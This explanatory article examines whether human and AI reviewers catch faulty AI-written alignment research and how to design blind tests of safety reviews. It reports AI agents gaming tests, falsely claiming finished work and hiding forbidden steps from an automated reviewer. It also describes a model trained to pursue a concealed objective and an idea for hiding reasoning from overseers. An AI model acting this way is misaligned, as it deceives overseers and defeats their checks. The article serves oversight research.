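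They can also find faults only in the areas they examine. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they probably wouldn't cover a false result about Heron 2's knowledge of viruses. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks and could better question such a result.

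## Would alignment researchers notice faulty alignment research?

There is little direct evidence on whether alignment researchers notice faults in each other's work, and the most relevant results are mixed. In 2025, three of four teams worked out what was wrong with a model that colleagues had secretly trained to misbehave. In 2026, ten safety researchers scored research proposals, and at first they agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

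AI agents now do some alignment research, which may make reviewing harder. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left in AI-written research will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### When models study their successors

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that several safety researchers have proposed in some form. In a hypothetical example, a developer uses its current model, Heron 2, to research whether the next model, Heron 3, is safe. People and AI agents combine the results into an overall estimate of the probability that Heron 3 is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer starts using Heron 3, including for the research on Heron 4. The agents do a larger share of the research with each generation.

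The plan could fail because Heron 2 sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to make Heron 3 safe. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and focus on errors that an honest Heron 2 makes and nobody notices.

### Research that is hard to mark

Some research tasks have clear criteria for success. For example, experts will usually agree on whether a proof is valid. People can judge some other tasks reliably without such criteria. Few people could define what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost everyone can recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically wrong.

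They think alignment research includes many such tasks. Researchers can't put Heron 3 in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to Heron 3 when it could do serious harm. Even an automated search for bad behaviour involves judgement, because the agent has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

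Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that a lot of alignment research isn't this hard to evaluate, because it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But in the medical trials with planted errors, individual reviewers did worse than that record suggests. Later research often corrects what reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment can't safely rely on that.

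The strongest evidence for Carlsmith's view comes from tasks with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failings in small models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each failing, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. On all ten, their top method also improved the score on another benchmark that was hidden from them.

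Twenty-eight experienced researchers suggested methods for seven of the failings, and the agents' best method beat the best human suggestion on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' figures was the best of about 150 attempts. A reviewer can check a method like this by running the hidden benchmark, without trusting the agent's description of its own work. It is much harder to judge whether the benchmark measures the kind of deception that matters.

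Engineers who test physical machines have pointed out, in reply to Bowkis and colleagues, that a team can list the situations that matter and measure how many of them its tests have covered. This makes part of a vague judgement checkable. It would reduce the problem, but it would not help much with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### What training for approval does to errors

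Developers train models partly on human ratings. When raters can't tell a correct answer from one that is wrong but convincing, the training rewards both. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the errors left after training will resemble the ones people miss.

For example, suppose a batch of Heron 2's papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Training then reduces each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

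| Batch | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 9 | 17 |

The detection rate falls from 74% to 35%, although the reviewers are as good as before. But fewer errors get past them, so this drop does not by itself mean the research has become more dangerous. For that to happen, the training would also have to teach Heron 2 to make new, more convincing errors, or Heron 2 would have to write many more papers.

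Training AI agents to do alignment research could plausibly lead to more errors that reviewers miss, because a confident wrong answer may take less work than a right one and earn the same approval. Agents can also write papers much faster than people, and two batches of papers written after training would contain more missed errors than one batch written before it. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers with a growing pile of papers may feel pressure to read each one quickly.

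Some critics argue that readers will know AI-written research is unreliable, so they will change their minds less when they read it. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence, with millions of AI-written papers worth perhaps as much as a few thousand human ones. This seems right for readers who know roughly how many errors remain. But in the example, the number of errors caught fell by 88% while the number missed fell by only 35%, so someone who judged Heron 2's progress by the errors caught would trust it too much.

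In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah compares this problem to hiring. An employer also risks choosing someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. Shah thinks the risk is more severe with AI, but that people should treat it in broadly the same way, as something to mitigate. Employers do cope with this risk, though partly because they can usually wait until bad work causes visible problems.

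### Mistakes a person would not make

Reviewers learn what to look for from the mistakes people make, and AI agents may make different ones. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could read the name and realise it was in a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check. A less obvious leak could come from the test's writing style. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small stylistic clues, which a test written by an AI agent might contain.

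An unfamiliar mistake can be easy to spot. Once someone has pointed out the file name, any reviewer can add it to a checklist. Bowkis and colleagues also describe a more extreme possibility, in which the solution for a very capable system depends on concepts that people can't follow at all. A checklist wouldn't help then, but this is a guess about future systems, and nobody has observed it.

AI reviewers might notice mistakes that people overlook, and several different systems together find more planted errors than the best one alone. But if the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the paper, it may overlook the same mistakes.

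### Ten papers and one assumption

Research can also mislead even when no single paper is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Someone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

The effect can be very large. Suppose people initially think Heron 3 is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each report one test. A safe model would pass all ten tests, while a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each.

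- If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.
- If the ten tests are really the same test in different forms, the probability is still 33%.
- If the tests are independent but there is a 10% chance that their shared theory is false, and in that case a scheming model would pass them all, the probability is about 9%.

Modest doubt about one assumption raises the estimated risk more than 90-fold. A reviewer reading each paper separately would find nothing to object to, because the mistake is in how someone combined them. Banks made a similar mistake before 2008, when they priced bundles of mortgages using data from years when house prices only rose.

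Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents will add to the problem because copies of one model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. There would also be many more papers to compare. But reviewers can catch such overlap when the body of evidence is small. The outside team that examined DeepMind's safety case noticed that its 11 tests of situational awareness amounted to only about three.

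One remedy would be to have an agent pick out the few papers that matter most, but people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second agent would try to predict the original findings from the new studies alone, which would show how much information the new studies had left out.

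### Overstated work without a hoaxer

Reviewers of AI-written research will see flawed documents even if nobody plants any. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave their own models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Such behavior is probably less common in ordinary work, because a model given an impossible task can only admit failure or pretend to succeed. Bowkis and colleagues also cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and agents that oversold unfinished work. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

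Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs in which their agents did real alignment research, and found cheating in 2.4%, or about 38 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark. Others hid a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, so that the automated reviewer would approve the method.

In that last case, a reviewer received a document with a deliberately hidden fault, although no person had meant to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues had prepared for this by requiring each agent to write a short paper on its method before it saw any results, and by having an AI monitor compare the paper with the code. A conference referee who saw only the paper would have had much less evidence. The true share of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, since that figure includes only detected cases.

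### A proposal to test researchers blind

*Agenda reflection testing automated alignment* describes a 2025 plan to give a group of AI safety researchers faulty research, or a faulty model, without revealing the flaws, and see whether they noticed. The author was interested in the "discernment gap", their term for the growing difficulty of catching subtle but critical errors in AI-written safety research. They pointed out that keeping a model from doing harm is a different problem from telling whether its research is correct.

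The reasoning behind the test was that researchers who miss fairly simple flaws are unlikely to find more complex ones. But if they caught every simple flaw, that would be little evidence that they could catch the subtle errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

The author now thinks that the experiment mostly doesn't work in its original form, "for various reasons", and says much the same about the whole agenda in *Preparing for Automated Alignment*. They still think a similar approach might work. After hearing a short early pitch, safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Ziegler were more confident that the question was worth testing than that this experiment would test it well. A funder was willing to consider the project if the right mentor joined, but the author didn't have time, and the project is now mostly inactive.

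The author doesn't list the reasons, but some are easy to imagine. Alignment is a small field, so researchers might recognise a doctored version of a published paper, as some reviewers did in the *BMJ* trial. The tester and the reviewer might also disagree about whether a flaw matters.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a more ambitious exercise, in which one team would tell an AI agent to hide errors across a collection of papers and another team would use AI to help find them. The results would show which kinds of error each kind of review misses. Unlike a test on single papers, the exercise could include faults in how evidence from different papers is combined.

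A similar test has already been done with research code. Leading AI models and people with AI assistance audited machine learning projects, some of which had been deliberately altered, and neither group reliably caught the changes.

### Four teams and a model with a secret

The blind-test proposal describes an experiment at Anthropic as the most similar work to date. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

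The aim was to get high scores from reward models, which imitate human raters by scoring a model's answers during training. The organisers made up 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing these flaws, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned the general aim and not just 47 separate habits. The organisers also trained it never to reveal why it behaved this way.

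The four teams knew nothing about this training. They talked to the model, tried to trick it into revealing secrets, and used tools that pick out concepts in its internal activity. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what had caused it and what else the model did for the same reason.

Three teams gave the right explanation and identified the 52 flaws. The key step was finding the small part of the training data that described the flaws. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

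With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. If access to the data made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. But the successful teams' account of how they found the answer makes it likely that access mattered.

The task was also easier than a real audit in some respects. Marks and colleagues warn that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong. The invented documents also made this model unusually likely to mention the reward model flaws, which it did 2.4% of the time when the organisers had it generate text without a prompt. The teams could assume that there was something to find, and they weren't given a normal model as a control, so the experiment can't show how often they would have wrongly flagged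 one.

### Why a faulty model is not a faulty paper

An auditor investigating a faulty model can keep asking it questions and follow up each odd answer, such as a sushi recipe that includes chocolate, with another experiment. A reader of a paper has only what its authors put in it, and if they left out the sushi recipe, the reader can't discover it by reading more carefully.

The audit teams also had to find something wrong with a model, whereas the mistake in a bad alignment paper may be in the step from the evidence to the conclusion, even if nothing is wrong with the model. For example, a developer could truthfully report that four expert teams had examined Heron 2 and found no hidden objective, without mentioning that none of them had seen the training data. Skill at interrogating models would not be enough for a reviewer to object, because the reviewer would have to know that access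 to the data can decide the outcome.

Marks and colleagues provide some evidence that researchers with good access to a model can find a serious fault in it. They did not test whether the same researchers would notice a misleading report of such an investigation.

### How often do safety researchers agree?

Scoring a test of reviewers requires knowing the right answers, but experienced people disagree about the answers to many questions in alignment research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured the extent of this disagreement in *TASTE*.

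The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals for safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores. The team checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair, who had not been part of the discussion.

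| Preferences compared | Agreement with the other pair |
| --- | --- |
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |

Neither discussion alone nor averaging the two partners' scores helped. Agreement was clearly better than chance only among researchers who had discussed a proposal and then said they were strongly confident. Bowkis and colleagues mention structured discussion as one way to improve human judgement, though they doubt it would be enough. These figures modestly support both points.

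The researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. A commenter in the online debate about *TASTE* doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion so quickly, and some of the disagreements do seem to have resulted from haste. According to the recorded discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, 6% because both people found it confusing, and 9% because one of them did not know about earlier work.

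More time might not settle the other disagreements as easily. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighted qualities such as importance and novelty differently.

### How disagreement limits a test

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited how often the same proposal could appear, which left 92 comparisons. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with 77% of the preferred answers. On the 50 comparisons where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

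Even a perfect judge would not score 100% on such a test, because some of the official answers are probably wrong. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and every researcher independently has the same chance of finding it. Then 77% agreement means each researcher is right about 87% of the time, which is also what a perfect judge would score. At the original 53% agreement, a perfect judge would score only 62%, so the test could barely distinguish a perfect judge from one who guessed.

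The real ceiling could be higher than 87%, because the team chose answers from confident researchers, who may be more accurate than the colleagues they were compared with. It could also be lower if most researchers in the field share a mistaken belief, because they would agree with each other and mark down a judge who is right.

This limits some tests of reviewers more than others. If a tester changes a number in a paper, the tester knows what is wrong, whatever the experts think. With a hollow submission, experts may disagree about whether the evidence is relevant to the claim. In TASTE, the largest identified source of disagreement among experts was how far they expected a result to generalize. A tester who treated one expert's opinion as the right answer would record some sensible reviews as misses or false alarms.

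The same limits apply to AI reviewers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the official answers 60% of the time, and most of the others scored close to chance. With so few comparisons, each figure could be off by about ten points. The models also overrated proposals that closely answered the original question, although they were instructed not to focus on that. They did worse than the researchers, but the researchers, unlike the models, had the benefit of discussing the proposals with a colleague.

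### Two AI proposals in a real competition

Before building the benchmark, Baig and colleagues ran a small experiment on people who did not know about it. In December 2025, they entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. The other entries came from researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The team had picked the two from 40 that a model had written and edited them lightly to match the usual format.

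None of the selectors noticed that an AI had written them. They ranked one last and the other 37th out of 74.

Neither proposal contained a planted fault, so the selectors' failure to recognise the author was not a failure of review. They ranked one at the bottom without any hint that it was unusual, which is mildly encouraging. The other's middle ranking is harder to interpret. Its research question was whether an AI agent could write its reasoning so that a second model, summarising it for human overseers, would leave out the worrying parts. Baig and colleagues think it ranked there partly because people can check little in half an hour or less, and partly because models can write good proposals. Two entries are too few to tell which mattered more.

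## How should a test of an AI safety review be designed?

In a good test, reviewers receive flawed and sound documents that look alike, without being told which are which, and the testers decide beforehand what counts as catching a flaw. The test also needs many documents, because if reviewers catch six of ten flawed ones, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Forensic laboratories and airports routinely test their staff with fake evidence and fake weapons, and have learned what tends to go wrong.

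### Choosing the question

Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model, Heron 2, has two internal teams that review safety cases before executives read them. The developer wants to know how often the teams notice that a case's evidence does not support its conclusion. This question is narrower than whether review works. For example, it excludes fabricated test results, because the teams would need computer logs to detect them.

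Comparing two ways of reviewing is often more informative than measuring one, because a single detection rate depends on how hard the tester makes the flaws to find. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, uses software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In 2016, GAO's *Aviation Security* explained that officials might replace an image that screeners nearly always spotted with a harder one, and might adjust one that screeners often missed. This keeps the exercise useful for training, but the detection rate may then change only because the images did.

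Giving two review procedures the same documents makes the task equally difficult for both. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared journals' usual process with review by junior reviewers who had training and an online tool. The junior reviewers were better at detecting inadequate reporting in clinical trials. The Heron 2 developer could similarly test whether its teams catch more flaws when they can question the engineers.

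### Ten safety cases and their flawed twins

The tester will have to use short safety cases, or single branches of long ones, because full-length cases would take too long to review. The outside review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, so 20 reviews at that pace would take one person almost seven years. The results may not apply to a 100-page document.

The tester starts with ten sound cases and makes a flawed copy of each, changing as little as possible. In one sound case, Heron 2 had eight hours for each attempt to get a password, and human experts usually succeeded in that time. In the flawed copy, each attempt lasted ten minutes and the experts failed too. The two versions have almost the same style and length. Each team reads five flawed cases and five sound ones, but never both versions of the same case. Together the teams produce ten reviews of flawed cases and ten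 of sound cases, which serve as controls.

The flaws should also have a severity grade, based on what would happen to the conclusion if the reader knew about them.

| Severity | Effect on the safety case | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fatal | Nothing is left to support the conclusion | Human experts also failed in the time allowed |
| Serious | The conclusion may be right, but deserves much less confidence | Heron 2 made 50 attempts, not 1,000 |
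| Minor | The decision would be the same | A table gives the wrong month for the test |

A tester who combines the three grades of flaw in one detection rate may reward reviewers who mainly catch minor errors. In this example, all ten planted flaws are fatal.

### Checking the answer key

Before the test, two experts who did not write the flaws should read each flawed case with the same material the reviewers will get. They know where the flaw is and must agree that it is real and fatal. Two others know only that the case contains a flaw, and look for it without a time limit. If neither finds it, the material may lack the information needed to find it. The tester should report how many flaws this check removed, because discarding every difficult one would make the reviewers look better than they are.

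The answer key needs checking, because a tester who trusts a wrong one may blame reviewers for errors they didn't make. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock evidence into its normal work. One analyst reported methamphetamine and cocaine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the testers had contaminated the sample. Another mock item, a cigarette dipped in the drug PCP, carried too little of the drug for anyone to detect.

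Independent readers should also check the sound cases for weaknesses. The tester should then repair or list each weakness, so that a reviewer's mention of a listed one doesn't count as a false alarm. Safety researchers disagree about a lot, as the scoring of research proposals in *TASTE* showed, so the tester should drop a case if the experts can't agree that its sound version is sound.

### Catching a flaw for the wrong reason

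The large journal hoaxes had no sound papers for comparison, but a comparison can also mislead if the sound papers differ from the flawed ones in other ways. Jiang and colleagues compared fake papers written by GPT-5 with real conference submissions. An AI reviewer might have told some of them apart by their style, without noticing that the experiments in the fake papers had never taken place. Comparing each sound paper with a copy that has a flaw edited in mostly avoids this problem, provided the editing leaves no other signs.

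The fake weapons that software projects onto airport X-ray images can also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from their own European airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a badly placed weapon or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

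Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fake weapons, but some may have been reacting to odd-looking pictures. When undercover teams carried real objects through US checkpoints, screeners failed to stop weapons or explosive materials 95% of the time in one round, Good Morning America reported. The two figures come from different countries and different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to unrealistic images alone. It is still a good reason not to treat a high score on artificial tests as a measure of security.

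Houston's analysts recognised 51 mock cases as tests, about 6% of those meant to pass as real. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the testers began writing more messily, sometimes with their non-dominant hand. Some blood samples arrived together with consecutive case numbers. One examiner became suspicious because a gun "smelled familiar". It was a test, although she had never examined that gun.

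The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a mock case and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts also have to explain their suspicion, which helps the testers improve. A tester of safety reviews could likewise ask reviewers which submissions they suspect are tests, and why, then report the detection rate with and without the cases they recognised.

### Who should know about the test?

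Reviewers may learn about a test from the people around them. Some police officers in Houston let the laboratory submit mock requests in their names. The laboratory tells the officer after submitting each one, so that the officer does not reveal the test if an analyst calls with questions. In the Heron 2 test, the engineers who answer reviewers' questions would also have to know about the test and keep it secret.

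The results also depend on who runs the test. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed about 15,600 covert tests in which TSA staff tried to get simulated bombs and other forbidden items past screeners. Local airport staff ran some of the tests and a headquarters team ran others, using the same scenarios. At passenger checkpoints, screeners consistently did better when local staff ran the tests, and the gap was larger than the TSA's quality standard allowed. For checked baggage, the two sets of results were close enough to meet the standard.

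GAO's investigators saw how screeners could find out about a test. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. A screener at another said that colleagues often recognised the bag because officials used the same one every time. The TSA had also been reporting the local results, which were more flattering, to the White House budget office as a measure of performance. A developer's head of safety review might have a similar interest in a good score, which is a reason to let someone outside the department run the test.

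Another TSA office takes more care. It tells the airport's security director only just before testing starts, tests several checkpoints at once, and stops after the first round, because screeners could warn each other. It also writes down beforehand which results it will exclude, such as those from an officer who has already seen the same item. Otherwise a tester could drop inconvenient results and justify it afterward.

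Testers can also keep the people who score the reviews from knowing which version of the case the reviewers read. Each scorer gets a review and a description of the flaw that the case may contain. If a reviewer read the sound version and objects to a ten-minute limit that isn't in it, the objection is a false alarm.

Even reviewers who have agreed to be tested should not know which documents are part of the test. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories received both declared and disguised test samples. False positives and false negatives were both more common with the disguised samples. This fits the suspicion that announced tests make reviewers look better than they normally are.

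### Deciding what counts as a catch

In *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), the Houston laboratory reported on 51 mock cases in which examiners had to say whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match. But they called the evidence inconclusive in 40% of the 558 comparisons with a known answer, and in 74% of those where the items came from different guns.

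The examiners' error rate was therefore 0% if "inconclusive" is an acceptable answer, and 40% if it isn't. Neuman and colleagues count it as acceptable, partly because they deliberately included damaged bullets and guns that leave poor marks. This is reasonable, but they didn't consistently record beforehand which comparisons they expected to be inconclusive, so it is hard to tell how many of these answers were good judgement rather than missed chances to reach a conclusion.

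Safety reviewers can find the evidence inadequate but still agree with the conclusion, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's evidence. The Heron 2 tester should therefore record separately whether the reviewers named the planted flaw, whether they flagged the case (told the executives that its evidence was inadequate), and whether the executives refused to approve the case in the mock decision they make after reading the review.

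| Outcome in the invented test | Ten flawed cases | Ten sound cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers named the planted flaw | 4 | 0 |
| Reviewers flagged the case | 6 | 2 |
| Executives refused approval | 3 | 1 |

The reviewers flagged two of the flawed cases without naming the planted flaw. They also flagged two sound cases, so they would probably have flagged one or two of the flawed cases even if the tester had planted nothing in them. The executives approved three of the six flawed cases that reviewers had warned them about, and better reviewers could not have prevented those approvals.

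The tester should be cautious about recording why a reviewer missed something. TSA testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or not taking a procedure seriously enough. GAO watched headquarters testers do this and found that they ruled out two of the causes and chose the third by default. Asking the reviewer afterwards would probably be more informative.

### What can 20 reviews show?

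The developer decided beforehand that flagging a case would be the main outcome, so the detection rate is 6 ÷ 10 = 60% and the false alarm rate is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%. With so few cases, luck matters a great deal. The Wilson interval, a standard way of showing this uncertainty, gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Suppose review teams catch six of ten flawed cases and wrongly flag two of ten sound ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83% for the detection rate and from about 6% to 51% for the false alarm rate. The intervals overlap, so the test is weak evidence that the teams can tell flawed cases from sound ones. Teams that flagged eight of the 20 cases at random would catch six or more of the flawed ones about one time in 12. To estimate the detection rate to within ten percentage points, the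 tester would need about 90 flawed cases.

The same formula shows how much some well-known tests can support.

| Test | Result | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics boards that approved GAO's fake gel | 1 of 3 | 33% | 6% to 79% |
| Fake products that Energy Star certified | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| Journals that accepted Bohannon's paper, of those that decided | 157 of 255 | 62% | 55% to 67% |

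One approval among three boards could come from a system that almost always refuses bad trials or from one that approves most of them. The uncertainty is even greater because GAO did not pick the boards at random.

### What gets through in real use

Executives mainly need to know how far they can trust a safety case that has passed review. This depends on the detection rate (D), the false alarm rate (F), and the share of real submissions that are flawed (b):

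share of passed cases that are flawed = b(1 − D) ÷ [b(1 − D) + (1 − b)(1 − F)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 real submissions are flawed. The teams pass 40 of these and 720 of the 900 sound ones. About 5% of the submissions that pass are therefore flawed (40 of 760), roughly half the original 10%. The teams catch 60 flawed submissions but also flag 180 sound ones.

Nobody knows what share of AI safety cases are fatally flawed, and the share of flawed cases among those that pass depends heavily on it. If 30% of all cases were flawed, about 18% of those that passed would be flawed. If 10% were flawed but the true detection rate were 31%, the bottom of its interval, nearly 9% of those that passed would be flawed.

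### When reviewers miss nothing

A perfect score also needs an interval. If reviewers miss none of n flawed documents, the "rule of three" gives an approximate upper limit for their true miss rate:

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three (3/n) approximates the miss rate m at which reviewers would have a 5% chance of catching the flaws in all n documents, which is the solution to (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05. For ten documents, the rule gives 30%, and the exact answer is 26%. A tester who wants to show that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of flaws needs about 60 flawed documents with no misses.

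The Houston laboratory reported that its staff had completed all 901 mock cases satisfactorily by the end of 2018. Examiners knew that 40 of these were mock cases, and analysts recognised another 51, which leaves 810 that staff had not identified. By the rule of three, the true failure rate for such cases is probably below 0.4%. But 368 of the 810 were blood alcohol tests, and only ten were examinations of phones and other devices, for which the same rule gives an upper limit of 30%.

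The laboratory also scored its tests fairly leniently. In one mock drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination, and went ahead with an analysis that made the examination impossible. In another, an analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases, but a stricter tester might have counted both as failures.

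### Estimating how many errors a document really has

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many errors a document contains that nobody planted. This method is called error seeding. Suppose a tester adds ten errors to a real risk report, and the reviewers find four of them along with six errors that the developer made itself. They have found 40% of the planted errors. If they also found 40% of the report's own errors, there must be 15 in all:

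estimated total = own errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found = 6 × 10 ÷ 4 = 15

If reviewers find four of ten planted errors and six of the report's own, this suggests that the report had about 15 errors of its own and that nine are still undiscovered. The estimate is rough because finding four of ten planted errors is consistent with a true detection rate between about 17% and 69%. The report's own errors could therefore total anywhere from nine to 36, and the range would be wider if it also accounted for luck in finding the six.

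The calculation also assumes that planted errors and the report's own errors are equally hard to find, which is often false. The report's own errors are probably harder to find, because its authors have already missed them. If reviewers find only 20% of them, the report has 30 errors of its own, twice the formula's estimate. The formula can also overestimate the number if the tester has kept only planted errors that a strong AI model could not find.

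Planted errors are most likely to be as hard to find as the report's own errors when the tester copies the types of error found in similar reports, in the same proportions. A tester who plants only wrong numbers can't estimate how many unstated assumptions or missing tests the report contains. Someone also has to confirm that the six "own errors" are real, and remove the planted ones before anyone relies on the report.

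### Do more reviewers help?

If each of k reviewers independently has the same chance p of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the *BMJ* trial, Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers noticed an average of 29% of the major errors in the first paper. Three independent reviewers, each with that chance of finding each flaw, would together find about 64% of them (1 − 0.71³).

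Reviewers who share blind spots find fewer flaws together than independent reviewers would. Suppose each reviewer finds 58% of one half of the flaws, and none of them ever notices the other half. Each reviewer finds 29% of all the flaws on average, but three together find only 46%, and no number of similar reviewers would find more than half. This could easily happen in a safety team whose members all learned the same methods. Adding a security expert or a statistician to such a team may help more than adding another alignment researcher.

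More reviewers can also produce more false alarms. If one objection is enough to flag a case, three independent reviewers who each wrongly flag 20% of sound cases will together wrongly flag 49% of them. A team can avoid some of these false alarms by discussing each objection before acting on it, but reviewers could also drop a correct objection during the discussion. The tester should therefore collect each reviewer's notes before the team meets.

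### When flaws are rare

Half of the cases in the Heron 2 test are flawed, probably a far higher share than in real work. People who look for rare things often miss them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was present, but they did not reliably become worse at telling targets from other objects. Professional screeners and radiologists did not clearly differ from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

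The effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Safety reviewers seldom get such feedback, so they may be somewhat less prone to the effect. Without feedback, the opposite can happen when people sort items into categories. As one category becomes rare, they start to include doubtful examples in it. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a fatal flaw might similarly begin to treat minor flaws as fatal. Reading a safety case for a week is very different from glancing at an X-ray, so nobody knows which effect would be stronger, or whether either would occur.

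The difference could affect what executives conclude from the test. If the Heron 2 teams caught only 40% of flawed cases in everyday work and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones, about 7% of the cases they passed would be flawed, not the 5% the test suggested. A tester could get closer to everyday conditions by mixing a few flawed cases into many sound ones, or into the teams' real work.

Regular planted flaws might also keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer, students also found more of the Ts in the original displays, without raising more false alarms.

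The benefit did not extend to targets that the extra displays left out. When students had to look for either a T or an O and every extra display contained a T, they got no better at finding Os. So if a tester plants only statistical mistakes, reviewers may get better at spotting those but not other kinds of flaws.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also raised the number of false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known test images did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. A safety team with little money might do better to spend it on a second reviewer.

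### AI reviewers that have seen the test

An AI reviewer that reads each case in a new conversation has no memory of how rare flaws have been, so rarity should matter less. It can also read both versions of a case with no memory of the first when it reads the second, which gives the tester twice as many comparisons from the same material.

But an AI reviewer may have seen the document during training. DeepMind's safety case and the outside criticisms of it are both public, so a model trained on them could repeat the criticisms without finding the problems itself. If a tester altered a published safety case, the model might notice that a sentence differed from the original. Controls would not reveal this, because the model would also correctly pass the unaltered version and get an excellent score.

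The safest material is new and unpublished. Very recent papers, like those that Zubeldia and colleagues used, are the next best choice, but a test set built from them goes out of date with each new model. Testers should also keep the flawed versions and the answer key off the internet, and check whether the company that runs the model is allowed to train on what they send.

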